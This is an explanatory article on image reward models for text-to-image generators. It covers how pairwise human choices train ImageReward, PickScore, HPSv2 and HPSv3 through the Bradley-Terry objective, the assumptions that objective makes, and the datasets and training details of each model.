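# Scalar reward models for text-to-image generation: trained on pairs of images, used on single images

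## What is an image reward model, and what is it used for?

An image reward model is a neural network that takes a picture and the text request (the prompt) used to generate it, and returns a number that estimates how much people will like the picture. It learns to do this from people's choices between two pictures for the same prompt. Researchers then use it to score pictures individually.

In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) gave their annotators an example with two images generated for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". One image shows a cat with elf ears instead of horns. The other has a badly broken structure, repeated parts and a lot of blur. Annotators who follow the guidance rank the elf-eared cat first, even though the horns are missing. Wu and colleagues collected nearly 800,000 choices between images and trained a model, HPSv2, on about 645,000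 of them. The trained model can score a single image for a given prompt. For example, it gave a score of 29.93 to a new image for "A fantasy illustration of a cat standing on a rooftop", without comparing it to another image.

All these cats came from text-to-image generators, models that make an image from a prompt. Many generators are diffusion models. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains that training gradually adds random noise to real images, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the generator starts from fresh noise and removes it over dozens of steps, guided by the prompt at each step. Flow matching, a related method, learns a velocity that moves noise towards a finished image. With both methods the result depends on the starting noise, so one prompt can give many different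 images, some much better than others.

That training doesn't measure whether people like the resulting images. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *ImageReward* that the training data are noisy and differ from what users actually request. Generators get the number of objects wrong, draw people with too many limbs, or settle on a style that most people dislike. When annotators checked images against a list of such faults, malformed bodies were the most common, with an average frequency of about 21% across prompt categories. A person can spot an extra arm in a second, but paying people to check images is expensive, and a generator produces images faster than anyone can look at them.

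A reward model is trained on human judgements to estimate how much people will like an output. The idea comes from work on language models such as InstructGPT, where a reward model scores outputs in place of human judges while the language model trains.

### Why people compare images instead of rating them

A pairwise comparison is a human judgement of which of two images for the same prompt is better. It doesn't need a rating scale, which each judge would interpret differently. One person's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8, and the same person's ratings may drift over an afternoon. Some datasets do use roughly this kind of rating. AVA holds people's ratings of photographs, and Simulacra Aesthetic Captions holds almost 200,000 ratings of generated images.

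Comparing images in pairs does not make people agree, though. Xu and colleagues, who spent months designing an annotation system, say that one person can easily pick a favourite from a pair, but a group can hardly agree on shared criteria for a very large number of pairs. Their annotators rated each image on seven-point scales for its fit to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, and then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt from best to worst. The reward model was trained on pairs taken from these rankings.

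*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected comparisons from the public through a web app. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and clicks on the better one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the loser and the user chooses again. The images are therefore judged by the person who wanted the picture, rather than by a hired annotator. A pilot tried four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties, and the last did best on both user engagement and agreement between judges. The pilot didn't test ratings, so it doesn't show whether comparisons work better than marks out of ten. The case that they do rests on the argument about private scales, which is plausible and which most of the field has accepted.

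An image reward model is trained on pairs of images, but it produces a pointwise score, a number given to one image and its prompt without using any other image. The *Model Card for PickScore v1* lists a prompt and a generated image as the input and a score as the output. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model relates these scores to the training pairs by turning the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer one image to the other.

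### The networks and the four models

Researchers build these scorers by taking a network that already relates images to text and training it further on human choices.

CLIP, the most common starting point for image reward models, has one encoder for text and one for images, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. It was trained on image-caption pairs from the internet to predict which caption belongs to which image. The closeness of the two lists measures how well the text and image match, and after further training on human choices between images, this closeness is used as the score.

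BLIP is another network for images and text. CLIP encodes the two separately, but the part of BLIP that Xu and colleagues use combines the image with the text while encoding the text. A small added network then turns the combined features into one number.

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) used one called Qwen2-VL because they considered the features from CLIP and BLIP too limited to capture what people respond to in a picture. Here too, a small network on top of the model produces the score.

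Four reward models come up again and again in what follows:

- ImageReward (2023) starts from BLIP and learned from rankings by trained annotators.
- PickScore (2023) starts from CLIP and learned from the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users.
- HPSv2 (2023) also starts from CLIP, and learned from hired annotators who ranked images from several different generators, with some real photographs among them.
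- HPSv3 (2025) starts from a vision-language model, and its data add newer generators and high-quality photographs.

Each is a scalar reward model: one prompt and one image go in, one number comes out.

### Four uses of the score

Kirstain and colleagues listed the possible uses when they released PickScore, and the list has held up.

Reward models are used to compare image generators. Each generator makes images for the same set of prompts, and the reward model's scores for those images are averaged. Wu and colleagues use 3,200 prompts, 800 in each of four styles. On their animation prompts, the averages run from 23.34 for GLIDE, an early diffusion model, to 28.24 for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a community variant of Stable Diffusion. Ma and colleagues use 12,000 prompts and 11 generators, and their averages run from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors.

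Before 2023, text-to-image models were usually evaluated with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the raw CLIP score. FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones and ignores the prompts. In tests by Kirstain and colleagues, FID ranked nine generator settings in nearly the reverse of the human order (a correlation of −0.900, against 0.917 for PickScore), and CLIP agreed only weakly with users' choices (0.313, against 0.790 for PickScore).

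The 2023 models have themselves become standard tools. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) uses both HPSv2 and ImageReward for evaluation, and says that HPSv2 ranges from 0 to 100 and ImageReward from 0 to 1. Yet all 20 generators in Wu and colleagues' own benchmark have average HPSv2 scores between 23 and 29, and Xu and colleagues report an average ImageReward score of −1.24 for one generator. Perhaps the 2025 paper rescaled the ImageReward scores. If it did not, the mistake is easy to make, since none of these scales has a natural unit or zero.

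In **best-of-n selection**, the user generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts, with 100 images for each. The images came from 5 starting noises and 20 wordings of the prompt, some of which added phrases like "award-winning, professional". Human judges preferred PickScore's choice to CLIP's in 71.3% of cases, to a random image from the plain prompt in 71.4%, to a random image from the same 100 in 82.0%, and to an older aesthetics predictor's choice in 85.1%. The aesthetics predictor therefore seems to have been no better than picking at random from the same 100 images, at least on this small test.

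Ma and colleagues spread the selection over several rounds. They first use HPSv3 scores to choose which of four generators suits the prompt. That generator makes a batch of images, and the top-scoring image, with some noise mixed back in, becomes the starting point for the next batch. The average score rose from 11.59 in the first of these rounds to 12.84 in the fourth, but this rise is close to guaranteed because the same model was used to choose the images and to measure the improvement. Their human study is better evidence. Across 100 images, the version with HPSv3 won 87% of its comparisons with the same procedure run on ImageReward.

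**Filtering data.** Generators learn from very large collections of images, many of them poor, and scores offer an easy way to remove the poor ones. Wu and colleagues note that the aesthetics predictor was used this way for Stable Diffusion. It was trained on ratings rather than pairs, so it is related to the four reward models but is not one of them. Ma and colleagues also used an aesthetics predictor to select photographs for their dataset. They kept the top 10% within each category, 57,759 photographs in all, because some categories, such as products, get lower scores overall. A single cutoff would have excluded good product photographs in favor of mediocre ones from higher-scoring categories.

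A reward model can also sort a generator's own images before further training. Xu and colleagues tested such a method, with ImageReward scoring the images. The method also trains on real images, and it labels the poor generated images so that the generator learns to tell them apart. On real users' prompts, judges preferred the resulting generator to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in about 55% of comparisons.

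**Training generators.** Choosing one picture from 64 takes 64 times the computation of generating just one, which is why Xu and colleagues say they changed the generator itself. In their method, ReFL, the generator makes an image, ImageReward scores it, and the training procedure calculates how to change the generator's weights to raise the score. It then adjusts them slightly and repeats. Judges preferred the trained generator's images to the original's in about 59% of comparisons on the same kind of prompts. The gain is modest, but it requires no extra computation each time someone makes a picture.

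Reinforcement learning works toward the same goal by having the generator make images and raising the probability of those that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. Direct preference optimization instead trains the generator on the pairwise comparisons and needs no separate reward model. Ouyang and colleagues leave the generator's weights unchanged and use the reward to steer each image as it is generated.

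### Two questions about the number

These uses depend on the score to different degrees. Best-of-n selection requires only the order of several images for one prompt, which is the kind of judgement the annotators made. A data filter with a fixed cutoff also compares images across prompts, such as a castle and a bowl of soup. Annotators never made such comparisons, because both images in a training pair share a prompt. The shampoo bottle is a warning here, even though its score comes from a predictor that learned from ratings. So the first question is what a score learned from pairs means for a single image. For example, the rooftop cat's score of 29.93 is above every generator's average in the HPSv2 benchmark. That helps in interpreting the score, but it doesn't establish that people will like the image.

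The second question is what information a single score leaves out. The elf-eared cat won its comparison even though it lacked horns, the only unusual thing the prompt requested. Wu and colleagues intended this, since their guidance ranks a clear, attractive image above a badly distorted one even when the distorted one fits the prompt better. Xu and colleagues likewise tell annotators that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than fit to the prompt. Someone has to decide how to weigh these qualities, and other people would weigh them differently. The training data records a win for one image but doesn't separately record the missing horns, so a user who cares more about the horns than the blur can't recover that information from the score.

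## How does the Bradley-Terry objective turn choices into scores?

A training pair records only which of two images somebody preferred. The Bradley-Terry model connects that choice to the images' scores through a probability:

P(image 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the network's scores for the two images, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. As r₁ increases relative to r₂, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it.

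Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed this model in 1952. Bradley came to it through taste tests and similar experiments, which lack a natural measuring scale. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) thinks Ernst Zermelo proposed it first, in 1929, as a method for rating chess players. In the original version, every item has a positive "worth" π, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability π₁ / (π₁ + π₂). Setting π = e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^(r₁) gives the logistic formula above.

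In one of Bradley's examples, tasters made 372 comparisons among four variations of a product, but nobody compared the third with the fourth. The fitted worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. From these the model predicts that 62% of tasters would choose the third over the fourth. It also predicts that 69% would choose the second over the third, and tasters actually chose the second in 46 of 63 comparisons, or 73%.

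Each of those four variations had its own score, fitted to dozens of votes. An image dataset has hundreds of thousands of images, and many of the pairs get only one vote. Researchers therefore use all the votes to train a single network that computes a score from an image and its prompt. A vote on one cat image changes the scores of other cat images, including ones that nobody has compared. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes this use of the Bradley-Terry model as standard.

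### Hidden liking plus noise

The formula follows from a simple model of how people choose. A person's liking for each image equals the image's score plus random noise, and they choose the image they like more at that moment. Image 1 wins if its lead in score is larger than the advantage the noise gives image 2. If the two noise terms are independent and both follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula exactly.

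The noise represents everything the score leaves out, such as a judge's lapse of attention or dislike of purple. The formula fits two different situations equally well. A probability of 0.69 could mean that each person would choose image 1 69% of the time, or that 69% of people would always choose it and the rest never would.

### From a choice to a push on two scores

Training searches for network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write r_w for the winner's score and r_l for the loser's. The model then gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(r_w − r_l), and if the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a better fit into a smaller number. Each pair contributes

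loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l) = log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w))

This is the loss that Xu and colleagues use for ImageReward, averaged over pairs.

For a pair with p = σ(r_w − r_l), the derivative of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the winner's score and +(1 − p) with respect to the loser's. Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with equal force, 1 − p. This push acts through the network's weights, so the scores may not move by exactly equal amounts. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it doesn't change when a prompt offset, the same amount for every image, is added to the scores of all images for one prompt.

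Suppose two images have scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that people prefer the first image with probability 0.69. If the annotator chooses the first image, the loss is 0.371, and the gradient raises the first score and lowers the second with magnitude 0.31 on each. If the annotator chooses the second image, the loss is 1.171, and the gradient lowers the first score and raises the second with magnitude 0.69 on each.

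| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The push shrinks as the model scores the chosen image further above the rejected one. A pair has almost no further effect if the chosen image is already 4 points ahead, but if it is 4 points behind, the push is close to its maximum of 1. That is sensible if the annotator was right, but a pair where the annotator clicked on the wrong image can get the same strong push.

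Suppose that 100 people compare the two images and 69 choose the first. At a gap of 0.8, their votes widen the gap with a total force of 69 × 0.31, or about 21.4. The other 31 votes narrow it with a force of 31 × 0.69, which is also about 21.4, so the scores don't change. With enough votes on a pair, the gap settles where the predicted probability equals the share of votes for the first image.

With a single vote, the score gap has no such resting point, because the push to widen it shrinks but never reaches zero. Bradley describes the same problem in small experiments. When some items win every comparison against the others, the best-fitting worth of the losers is zero, which means an infinite gap in scores. In an image reward model, the other pairs limit the gap because they train the same weights, and training also stops after a limited number of steps.

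### The same loss in other notation

The papers on PickScore and HPSv2 write their loss in a way that looks different. They pass the two scores through a softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of both. This gives two predicted probabilities, q₁ and q₂, that add up to 1. The recorded choice becomes a target, [1, 0] if the person preferred image 1 and [0, 1] if they preferred image 2. The loss is the KL divergence between the target and the prediction, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

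loss = t₁(log t₁ − log q₁) + t₂(log t₂ − log q₂), where q₁ = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

With the target [1, 0], the second term has zero weight. In the first term, log 1 is zero, which leaves −log q₁. Dividing the top and bottom of q₁ by e^(r₁) gives 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), which is σ(r₁ − r₂), so the loss is again −log σ(r₁ − r₂). In the example, the exponentials of 1.2 and 0.4 are 3.32 and 1.49, so q₁ is 3.32 / 4.81 = 0.69, which matches σ(0.8).

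Ma and colleagues give this argument in the supplement to the HPSv3 paper. Some intermediate lines reverse the difference inside the sigmoid, but the final formula is correct. In the main text, they criticize training with KL divergence because it overlooks inconsistent annotations. By their own proof, that criticism applies just as much to ImageReward, whose paper never mentions KL divergence in its loss. The proof also means that the differences between ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 have to come from their data, networks and training details, since all three use the same loss for a pair with a clear winner.

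### Ties and rankings

The basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties, but Pick-a-Pic's users could declare one. Kirstain and colleagues set the target for a tie to [0.5, 0.5], which counts as half a win for each image. In the KL form, the push on each score is the target minus the predicted probability. For the images with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, that is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for the first and +0.19 for the second. A tie therefore pulls the scores together, and the loss reaches zero when they are equal. The target is the same whether the user loves both images or finds both useless.

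The trained model still can't predict a tie, because its probabilities for the two images sum to one. Users could choose a tie, so Kirstain and colleagues added a rule after training to compare the model's predictions with users' choices. If the two probabilities differ by less than a threshold, the prediction counts as a tie. Kirstain and colleagues chose the threshold for each model on separate validation data.

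Rankings have to be split into pairs. A ranking of k images without ties contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so Xu and colleagues get up to 6 pairs from four images and up to 36 from nine. For HPSv2's training data, Wu and colleagues collected one annotator's ranking for each of 107,515 groups of four images, which gives 645,090 comparisons at six per group.

These pairs are not independent. Once an annotator has placed image A above B and B above C, A's win over C follows. Six separate votes on four images could come out in 64 ways, but there are only 24 possible rankings. The loss nonetheless treats the six pairs as independent. If the annotator dislikes the style of one image, that dislike affects three of the six pairs. The 645,090 comparisons are therefore better thought of as 107,515 judgements, each a ranking of four images.

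The number of pairs also affects how much each prompt counts. Without correction, a prompt with nine ranked images has six times the weight of a prompt with four. Kirstain and colleagues faced a similar imbalance because some prompts recur often in Pick-a-Pic, so they weighted each pair in inverse proportion to its prompt's frequency.

The loss can also use a whole ranking at once. Ouyang and colleagues mention the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the images, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With two images, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

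### What the formula assumes about people

So far the formula has been taken for granted, but it makes four strong assumptions about how people choose.

The Bradley-Terry objective assumes that every image for a prompt has a single score on a common scale, and that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores. For the prompt about the horned cat, this means that a missing horn and a blurred face must trade off at a fixed rate. The assumption can be tested. If 69% of people prefer cat A to cat B, and 69% prefer B to C, each preference implies a score gap of 0.8. The gaps add up to 1.6, so 83% should prefer A to C. If a survey found 70% instead, no set of three scores could reproduce all three results.

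Bradley describes a formal version of this check, which compares the model with a looser one that gives every pair its own probability. The taste test data passed. In his experience, the model usually fits data on food and consumer products well, and when it fails, it is often because some items have a characteristic that the others lack and that sways people's choices. This is a concern for generated images, where one picture may have a sixth finger and the next may not. Images also vary in more ways than versions of one food product do. Su and colleagues point out that the two images in a pair often differ in style, artifacts and content all at once.

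The formula also assumes that an image's score depends only on the image and the prompt, not on the other image in the pair. If an image shows a cat with slightly crooked paws, the paws may be the first thing people notice when the other image shows a flawless cat, but they may go unnoticed when the other cat has three tails. Under the formula, the paws must lower the image's score by the same amount in both cases.

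This assumption lets researchers score one image alone. During training, the network processes the two images separately with the same weights, and they are compared only when the loss subtracts one score from the other. After training, researchers can therefore leave out the second image. The published HPSv2 score, for instance, is the closeness of one image to its prompt, multiplied by 100. The single-image score is a consequence of how researchers built the model, and people's choices did not show that such a number exists. If the other image does influence people's choices, an image's trained score will be some compromise over the images that were paired with similar images in the training data.

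Bradley-Terry gives each image a single score, so the preferences it predicts are transitive. If it predicts that most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, it must also predict that most prefer A to C. But suppose A has large horns and a lot of blur, B has small horns and a little blur, and C has no horns and is perfectly sharp. Someone might choose B over A and C over B because the preferred image is sharper and the difference in horns seems minor, then choose A over C because C has no horns. Three scores can't represent this cycle.

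The early datasets could hardly have revealed a cycle in one person's choices. An annotator who ranks four images from best to worst can't express a cycle. Pick-a-Pic's users never see a rejected image again within one run of choices, so it is never compared with a later winner. Cycles could still appear when researchers combine several people's choices. HPSv3's annotators compared all the images for a prompt in pairs, so even one annotator's choices could contain a cycle.

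Finally, the formula assumes the same amount of noise for every pair, which seems doubtful. A score gap of 0.8 predicts a 69% preference whether the pair is two nearly identical photographs of a cat or a photograph and a watercolour. But if the cat in one of the two photographs has an extra leg, almost everybody will choose the other photograph, while the choice between a photograph and a watercolour depends much more on who is looking.

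Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 62.1% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2. More generally, agreement was lower when two generators were close in quality. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, so the basic shape of the curve looks reasonable. But the pattern would also appear if some kinds of pairs were noisier than others, so it doesn't show whether the noise is equal across pairs. HPSv3 relaxes the equal-noise assumption by having the network estimate both a score and the spread of that score for each image.

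### Two alternatives

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. In his version, each item produces a sensation whose strength is normally distributed around a typical value, and the judge reports which sensation was stronger. The common form, Case V, gives all items the same variance and all pairs the same correlation. Case V therefore makes the same four assumptions as Bradley-Terry and differs only in the shape of the noise.

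The choice between the two models makes little difference in practice. Bradley reports that they give very similar results and likens the choice to that between logit and probit, two standard curves for yes-or-no data. A score gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 69% under the logistic formula and 68% under normal noise, after dividing the gap by 1.7 in the normal model to match the scales. The models differ more when an annotator chooses an image that the model had scored far below the other. The push to correct the scores then never exceeds 1 under the logistic model, but keeps growing with the gap under normal noise, so an accidental click can affect the logistic model less.

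A pairwise judge departs further from Bradley-Terry. It looks at both images together and returns a choice, or a probability, without scoring either one, so it needs none of the four assumptions. It can give the crooked paws a lot of weight beside one cat and little beside another, and it can return a more decisive probability for the extra leg than for the watercolour. It can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so there may be no single winner. Choosing the best of 100 images takes 100 evaluations with a scalar reward model, whereas comparing every pair takes 4,950. A knockout tournament needs only 99 comparisons, but if the preferences aren't transitive, the winner may depend on the draw.

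## How were ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 built?

The four models differ mainly in who compared which images and in the network trained on the comparisons. HPSv3 also changes the loss, although its data and much larger network matter more.

### ImageReward: rankings by trained annotators

Xu and colleagues took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion, along with the resulting images. To get a varied selection, they turned each prompt into a list of numbers, linked it to the 150 most similar prompts, and picked prompts one by one according to how many of their neighbours were still unpicked. This gave 10,000 prompts, each with four to nine images. ImageReward was therefore trained only on images from Stable Diffusion.

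A professional annotation company supplied the annotators, 95.8% of whom had at least a college-level education. Candidates studied the guidelines and took a test, and Xu and colleagues rejected those whose answers agreed too little with those of the researchers and the other annotators. Inspectors double-checked every annotation and reassigned the invalid ones. After two months the dataset had 8,878 usable prompts and 136,892 pairs, or about 15 pairs per prompt. Nearly two thirds of the prompts fall into two of the twelve categories, people and arts.

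The annotators ranked images by dragging them into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two images per slot. Two images in the same slot are tied, and ImageReward isn't trained on ties. Ranking nine images this way creates at least four ties, so it yields at most 32 training pairs, compared with 36 from a ranking without ties.

The network is BLIP plus a small network, called a head, that outputs the score. BLIP's image encoder computes features for each region of the picture. Its text encoder then processes the prompt through 12 layers, using cross-attention to add information from the image to each word's features. The features for "horns" can therefore include information from the region around the cat's head before the network has summarized the whole picture.

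The network soon began to overfit, improving on the training pairs while getting worse on others. To counter this, Xu and colleagues froze part of BLIP, leaving those layers' weights unchanged. Of the settings they tried, they got the best results with 70% of the transformer layers frozen, a learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 1 × 10⁻⁵, and batches of 64 pairs per adjustment. They trained the network on four A100 graphics processors.

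They also trained a CLIP version with a similar head. Its preference accuracy, the share of held-out human comparisons in which the model scores the preferred image higher, was 62.98% after training on about 8,000 prompts. BLIP reached 63.07% with only 1,000 prompts and 65.14% with 8,000. Xu and colleagues suggest that BLIP benefited from improvements to its original training data and from mixing image and text inside the encoder, but their experiment changes both at once, so it doesn't show why BLIP did better.

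Training on eight times as many prompts raised BLIP's accuracy by about two percentage points. These figures come from a test set of 466 prompts, which Xu and colleagues chose from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers, so its judgements are probably cleaner than those in the training data.

### PickScore: choices by app users

Kirstain and colleagues recruited the users of their app through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They did not test users beforehand, but they required a Gmail or Discord login and banned people who ran several copies of the app at once or clicked implausibly fast. They also limited each user to 1,000 interactions and raised this limit from time to time.

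PickScore's training set has 583,747 choices by 4,375 users on 37,523 prompts, an average of 133 per user. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of the larger Stable Diffusion XL. The app also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Some pairs therefore show two images from the same generator at different guidance scales, and these can be close in quality.

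Wu and colleagues later found that prompts occurring more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the choices in Pick-a-Pic, but only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. Without the weighting by prompt frequency, these few prompts could have strongly influenced the score. For validation and testing, Kirstain and colleagues set aside 1,000 prompts that do not occur in the training set, each from a different user, and kept one choice per prompt.

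PickScore starts from CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP, and needs no added head. Its score is

s(x, y) = T × (E_txt(x) · E_img(y))

where x is the prompt, y is the image, and the two E's are the lists of numbers from CLIP's text and image encoders. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. CLIP scales each list to length 1, so the inner product always lies between −1 and 1. Two images can then differ by at most 2, and the Bradley-Terry formula could never predict a preference stronger than σ(2), or 88%. The multiplier T, which CLIP learns in its own training, stretches the differences so that stronger predictions become possible.

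This design combines the prompt and the image only at the last step. The image encoder has to summarize the cat without access to the prompt, so its summary can't depend on whether the prompt mentions horns. The design also lets a user compare one image with many prompts after encoding the image only once.

Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore for 4,000 steps with batches of 128 pairs and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Training took less than an hour on eight A100s. They measured validation accuracy every 100 steps and kept the most accurate version. They didn't search for better settings, so a different learning rate might have improved the model.

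Kirstain and colleagues also tested a loss closer to CLIP's original training, in which the winning image has to beat both the other image in its pair and the images for other prompts in the batch. They hoped to preserve more of CLIP's general abilities, but accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test set was only 65.2%, compared with 70.5% for the ordinary loss. A likely reason is that most of the extra comparisons are easy, such as telling a panda from a bicycle, and don't help the model choose between two images of a panda.

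### HPSv2: more generators and cleaner prompts

Wu and colleagues thought the earlier datasets had two biases. Their images came almost entirely from Stable Diffusion and related models, and their prompts were full of fashionable style words. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of a website for digital art. A generator trained without such words would be at a disadvantage. Some prompts also have contradictory requirements, such as both Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism, which makes it hard for annotators to judge whether an image fits.

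They therefore had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts as single sentences without these additions. The rewritten prompts are easier to judge, but the cleaning can remove things the user wanted. One original prompt requested a Star Wars portrait of the actor Robert Redford as the character Jacen Solo, and the rewritten version no longer mentions Redford. Another rewritten prompt kept the goddess Isis but dropped the request for an oil painting. HPSv2 was thus trained on tidier prompts than people usually type, unlike PickScore, which was trained on prompts as people typed them.

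Another 28,172 of the training prompts are captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For these prompts, the original photograph is compared with the generated images. The photograph has an advantage because the caption was written to describe it.

The full dataset contains 798,090 choices and includes images from nine generators besides the photographs. Only four of the generators supplied training images: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0, DALL·E 2 and CogView2. The other five appear only in the test set, with 400 images each, to check whether the score works for generators the model hasn't seen.

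The test set has 400 prompts, 300 with nine images each and 100 with ten. Ten annotators ranked all the images for each prompt, which gives 15,300 pairs and 153,000 choices. The test images and the images in the 107,515 training groups total 433,760. The paper's summary gives this figure as the number of pairs, which appears to be a mistake.

Wu and colleagues employed 57 contractors, of whom 50 ranked images and seven checked the results. Each candidate ranked 300 groups of images as a trial, and 61% were hired. Because taste differs, a candidate who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired by explaining their choices well. The checkers reviewed at least 10% of the work. The annotators had no special training in art and were paid 20 yuan an hour.

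HPSv2 uses the same version of CLIP as PickScore, ViT-H/14. Wu and colleagues trained only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder. During training, the score is the inner product of the two encoders' outputs divided by a learned number τ, which scales the score as PickScore's multiplier does. The published score instead multiplies the inner product by a fixed 100, so a difference of one published point corresponds to one unit in the Bradley-Terry formula only if 1/τ is 100.

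Training again took 4,000 steps with batches of 128, at a learning rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. That makes 512,000 pairs, less than a full pass through the data of either HPSv2 or PickScore. Because the two models have so much in common, their differences probably come mostly from their data, though HPSv2's frozen layers and more careful tuning may also contribute.

Wu and colleagues chose the training settings with an automatic search for the highest accuracy on HPSv2's own test set. HPSv2 never trained on the test images, but they influenced the choice of settings, so its accuracy on that set is probably somewhat too high. This also weakens the check on the five unseen generators, because their images helped to select the settings.

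### HPSv3: newer images and a stricter filter

Generators had improved a great deal by 2025, but HPSv2's training data included none newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0. Ma and colleagues built HPDv3, a new dataset of 1.09 million images. About 371,000 are new images from generators, including recent ones such as FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3. Another 328,000 come from HPSv2's dataset, and 332,000 come from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose users see four images for each prompt and choose one. The rest are high-quality photographs. Vision-language models captioned the photographs, and the generators made competing images from the captions. Each generated image had the same aspect ratio as the photograph, so that shape wouldn't influence the choice between images.

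For the new pairs, Ma and colleagues used a test to select annotators. Twenty professional artists had judged 600 pairs, and candidates had to match their verdict on at least 16 out of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each new pair. In two sample records, judgements averaged 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, and the fastest took about one second.

Of the new pairs, Ma and colleagues trained only on those with a confidence score of at least 95%, although the paper elsewhere gives the threshold as 90%. The confidence score can differ from the share of annotators who agreed. In one sample record, eight of nine annotators (88.9%) agreed, and the confidence is 0.98.

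HPSv3's filter removes many mistakes, but it also removes much of the evidence about how small the score gap should be when people disagree. If people split 60 to 40 over two images, the Bradley-Terry model should learn to score them about 0.4 apart. The filter discards such a pair, and a pair with near-unanimous votes enters training labeled only with the winner.

The paper gives two sizes for the data, 1.17 million and 1.5 million pairs. The first is the number of comparisons in HPDv3, and the second is the number that HPSv3 trained on, which includes older datasets:

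- 652,000 newly annotated pairs, with photographs and generated images
- 250,000 pairs from HPSv2's dataset
- 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic
- 120,000 pairs from ImageReward's dataset
- 150,000 pairs from the choices of Midjourney users

These add up to 1.52 million. Without Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, they add up to 1.05 million, which is less than 1.17 million. Test pairs might explain some of that difference, but one passage describes all 1.17 million as training data.

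Only 43% of HPSv3's training pairs went through the new procedure with 9 to 19 annotators. The choices from Pick-a-Pic and Midjourney each come from a single user, and a single annotator ranked each group in HPSv2's training data. Ma and colleagues did screen the HPSv2 pairs with a model that had the same design as HPSv3 and was trained on a small hand-picked set. The screening may have removed bad labels, but it may also have removed correct ones that this kind of model tends to get wrong.

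The network is Qwen2-VL-7B, which has about seven billion weights. Ma and colleagues trained all of them, going through the data twice on 48 A800 GPUs with batches of 384 pairs and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

### A score with a spread

HPSv3 drops the equal-noise assumption by predicting two numbers for each image, a mean μ and a spread s. The image's score r is then a random quantity that follows a normal distribution, the usual bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation s. (Ma and colleagues write σ for the spread, but σ already stands for the logistic function here.)

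To predict a choice, imagine drawing one score for each image from its bell curve. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between these two draws into a probability. HPSv3's prediction is the average of this probability over all possible draws, weighted by how likely they are:

P(image 1 preferred) = ∬ σ(r₁ − r₂) N(r₁; μ₁, s₁²) N(r₂; μ₂, s₂²) dr₁ dr₂

The double integral reduces to a single integral over r₁ − r₂, because the logistic function depends only on that difference. Since r₁ and r₂ are independent and normal, their difference is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂².

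Suppose the means are 2 apart. With no spread, the prediction is σ(2), or 0.88, as in the ordinary model. If the two variances add up to 4, the difference has a standard deviation of 2. A draw one standard deviation above the mean gives a difference of 4 and a probability of 0.98, and a draw one standard deviation below gives a difference of 0 and a probability of 0.50. The higher draw raises the probability by only 0.10, while the lower draw reduces it by 0.38, because the logistic curve is almost flat near the top. Averaging over the whole bell curve gives about 0.78.

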